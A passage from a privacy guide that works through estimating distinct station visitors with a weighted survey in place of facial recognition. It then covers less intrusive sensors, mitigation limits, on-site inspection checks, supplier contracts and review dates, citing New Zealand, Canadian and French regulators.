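The station can instead combine its line counter with a one-question survey. Interviewers ask 1,000 randomly chosen visitors, "How many times have you come in through these doors in the past 30 days, including now?" In this simplified example, everyone gives one of three answers.

| Answer | People interviewed | Share of the 900,000 visits | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
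| Once | 200 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Four times | 300 | 270,000 | 270,000 / 4 = 67,500 |
| Twenty times | 500 | 450,000 | 450,000 / 20 = 22,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900,000 | 270,000 |

The same calculation fits in one line:

people = visits × average of (1 / number of visits per person)

Someone who comes 20 times in a month adds 20 visits to the total, so each visit should count as one twentieth of a person. The average is (200 × 1 + 300 × 1/4 + 500 × 1/20) / 1,000 = 0.3 people per visit, and 900,000 visits × 0.3 = 270,000 people.

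Regulars are heavily overrepresented among the answers, because interviewers at the door are 20 times as likely to meet a person who comes 20 times as one who comes once. Averaging the answers directly therefore gives too many visits per person, 11.4, and too few people, about 79,000 (900,000 / 11.4).

The margin of error depends on how much the values 1, 1/4 and 1/20 vary. Their average square is 0.22, so their variance is 0.22 − 0.3² = 0.13 and their standard deviation is about 0.36. For 1,000 answers, the standard error is 0.36 / √1,000, or about 0.0114. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average of 0.3, from about 0.278 to 0.322, so the number of people is probably between 250,000 and 290,000.

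This interval covers only the luck of the draw. The survey has other weaknesses, which can matter more.

- **Memory.** Mistakes by occasional visitors matter most. If 50 of the 200 people who said "once" had really come twice, the true figure would be 247,500. If all the regulars had come 18 times instead of 20, it would be only 2,500 higher than the estimate.
- **Refusal.** Commuters in a hurry may not stop. If people who come 20 times were half as likely to answer as everyone else, the true number would be about 195,000. Interviewers should therefore record refusals, and the station could compare the answers with the share of entries made on season tickets.
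- **Sampling.** Interviewers need to cover every door and all opening hours, for example by approaching every 900th person who enters, or about 33 a day. If they work only at midday they will miss commuters. People who enter in the same hour also tend to be alike, which makes the real margin of error wider. If this doubled the variance, the interval would run from about 242,000 to 298,000.
- **Counting errors.** The estimate depends on the line counter. If it misses 3% of entries, the estimate will be about 8,000 people too low.

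Someone who has already taken part should answer again if chosen again, because the survey samples visits, not people. The question must also ask for the same unit that the counter records. If a commuter enters twice a day but reports the number of days they came, the calculation counts them as two people.

Even the pessimistic figure of 195,000 is well above 150,000, so advertisers would pay the same rate. The face database therefore fails the necessity test in this case. If the higher rate began at 200,000, the station would need a better survey, but it still wouldn't have shown that it needed everyone's face.

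New Zealand's code lets an organisation wait until the end of a trial to prove necessity, though all the other rules apply from the start. The station could use a trial to run cameras and a survey side by side. But trying the survey first makes more sense, because a month's trial of the cameras would collect the faces of about 270,000 people before anyone knew whether the survey was good enough.

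### Less intrusive equipment

A line counter doesn't need to capture faces. An overhead depth sensor measures the distance to whatever is below it, so a head shows up as a peak. A heat sensor detects warm shapes against a cooler floor. Both can miscount people who walk close together. Depth sensors can also miscount when someone has luggage or carries a child on their shoulders, and heat sensors work less well when the floor is nearly as warm as the people on it. Neither type of sensor can count distinct people over a month.

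Buyers should check how a depth sensor works. Some send out light and time its return, but others compare pictures from two ordinary cameras and may be able to record video.

The Canadian guidance warns against relying only on a vendor's accuracy claims. A station can test a sensor by having two people separately count about 2,000 entries and comparing their counts with the sensor's for each 15-minute period, so that missed people and double counts don't cancel out over the day.

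Equipment that can't recognise anyone also faces fewer legal restrictions. New Zealand's biometric code doesn't cover detecting people without identifying them, for example to monitor queues, although general privacy law may still apply. According to the technology site ActuIA, the French regulator accepts smart cameras that produce only anonymous statistics, such as passenger counts that show travellers which metro trains are least crowded.

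If an operator does use recognition, several measures can reduce the risk, but each has limits.

If the camera processes the pictures itself, only totals have to leave it, so a thief can intercept less. The camera still collects faces, and under New Zealand's guide, holding a face for even a fraction of a second counts as collection. This design also works best with one camera, because counting distinct people across several doors requires the cameras to share templates.

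Rapid deletion is very effective for counts over a few seconds but can't help with a monthly one.

Changing the key for protected templates every day works much like changing the salt for hashed phone addresses every night. If nobody can reverse the transformation, destroying the key at midnight protects people even when their templates remain in a forgotten back-up. But the station can then count distinct people only within a single day, and staff can still search for Ana until the key is destroyed.

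Adding noise to the counts protects only the published figures, and it matters most when a count is small. For example, an exact count of one person at a side door at 3 a.m. could reveal when a particular night worker arrived.

### What to check on site

The installed system may differ from the one described in the documents. In the Canadian mall case, the face database was on a supplier's server that was no longer in use.

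An inspector should ask for a raw export of everything the system stores and have someone explain each field. A supposed line counter fails the check if the export contains a field with a long list of numbers for each entry, or a visitor number that reappears the next day. The check should also cover the supplier's servers, including those for testing and back-ups. Templates for 30,000 visits can take up no more space than one phone photograph, so looking for unusual storage costs or network traffic isn't enough.

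Deletion should be tested in practice. If a system keeps templates for a day, a volunteer can visit twice on Monday, to confirm that the system recognises a returning face, and again on Tuesday. If the system assigns Monday's visitor number on Tuesday, the deletion has failed. A new number suggests that the old template is gone but doesn't prove it, since the software may have failed to match the face, so the inspector should also look for Monday's records. The Canadian guidance requires permanent deletion from devices, cloud storage and back-ups, and this applies to suppliers too.

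Functions that are switched off can come back on, as 7-Eleven found when maintenance reactivated its tablets. Counting software may have many other functions. The French regulator, the CNIL (2024), describes camera software that can count the people in a space, detect abandoned luggage and detect whether someone is wearing a mask. The inspector should list the active functions before and after an update and ask who would be alerted if one changed. If staff can't say which functions are active, or would learn of a change only by chance, the safeguard isn't working. The accuracy test should also be repeated after updates.

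The contract should state what the supplier may collect, forbid it from using the data for its own purposes, require proof of deletion, and give the operator the right to inspect the supplier's systems. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that Cadillac Fairview's contract mentioned webcams but not the face analysis software, and gave the company and its supplier shared ownership of the data produced. A similar gap, or a clause that lets the supplier use recordings to improve its products, is a reason to delay approval.

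The approval should have an end date. The GDPR requires an operator to review its DPIA at least when the risk changes, and New Zealand's guide calls for regular checks that a system is still effective. The Canadian guidance recommends deciding in advance which problems, such as poor accuracy or unauthorised access, would lead the operator to suspend the system. At the review, the operator should be able to name a decision it made using the count. If it can't, or if the contract renewed automatically before anyone checked, the operator should switch the system off and delete the data.
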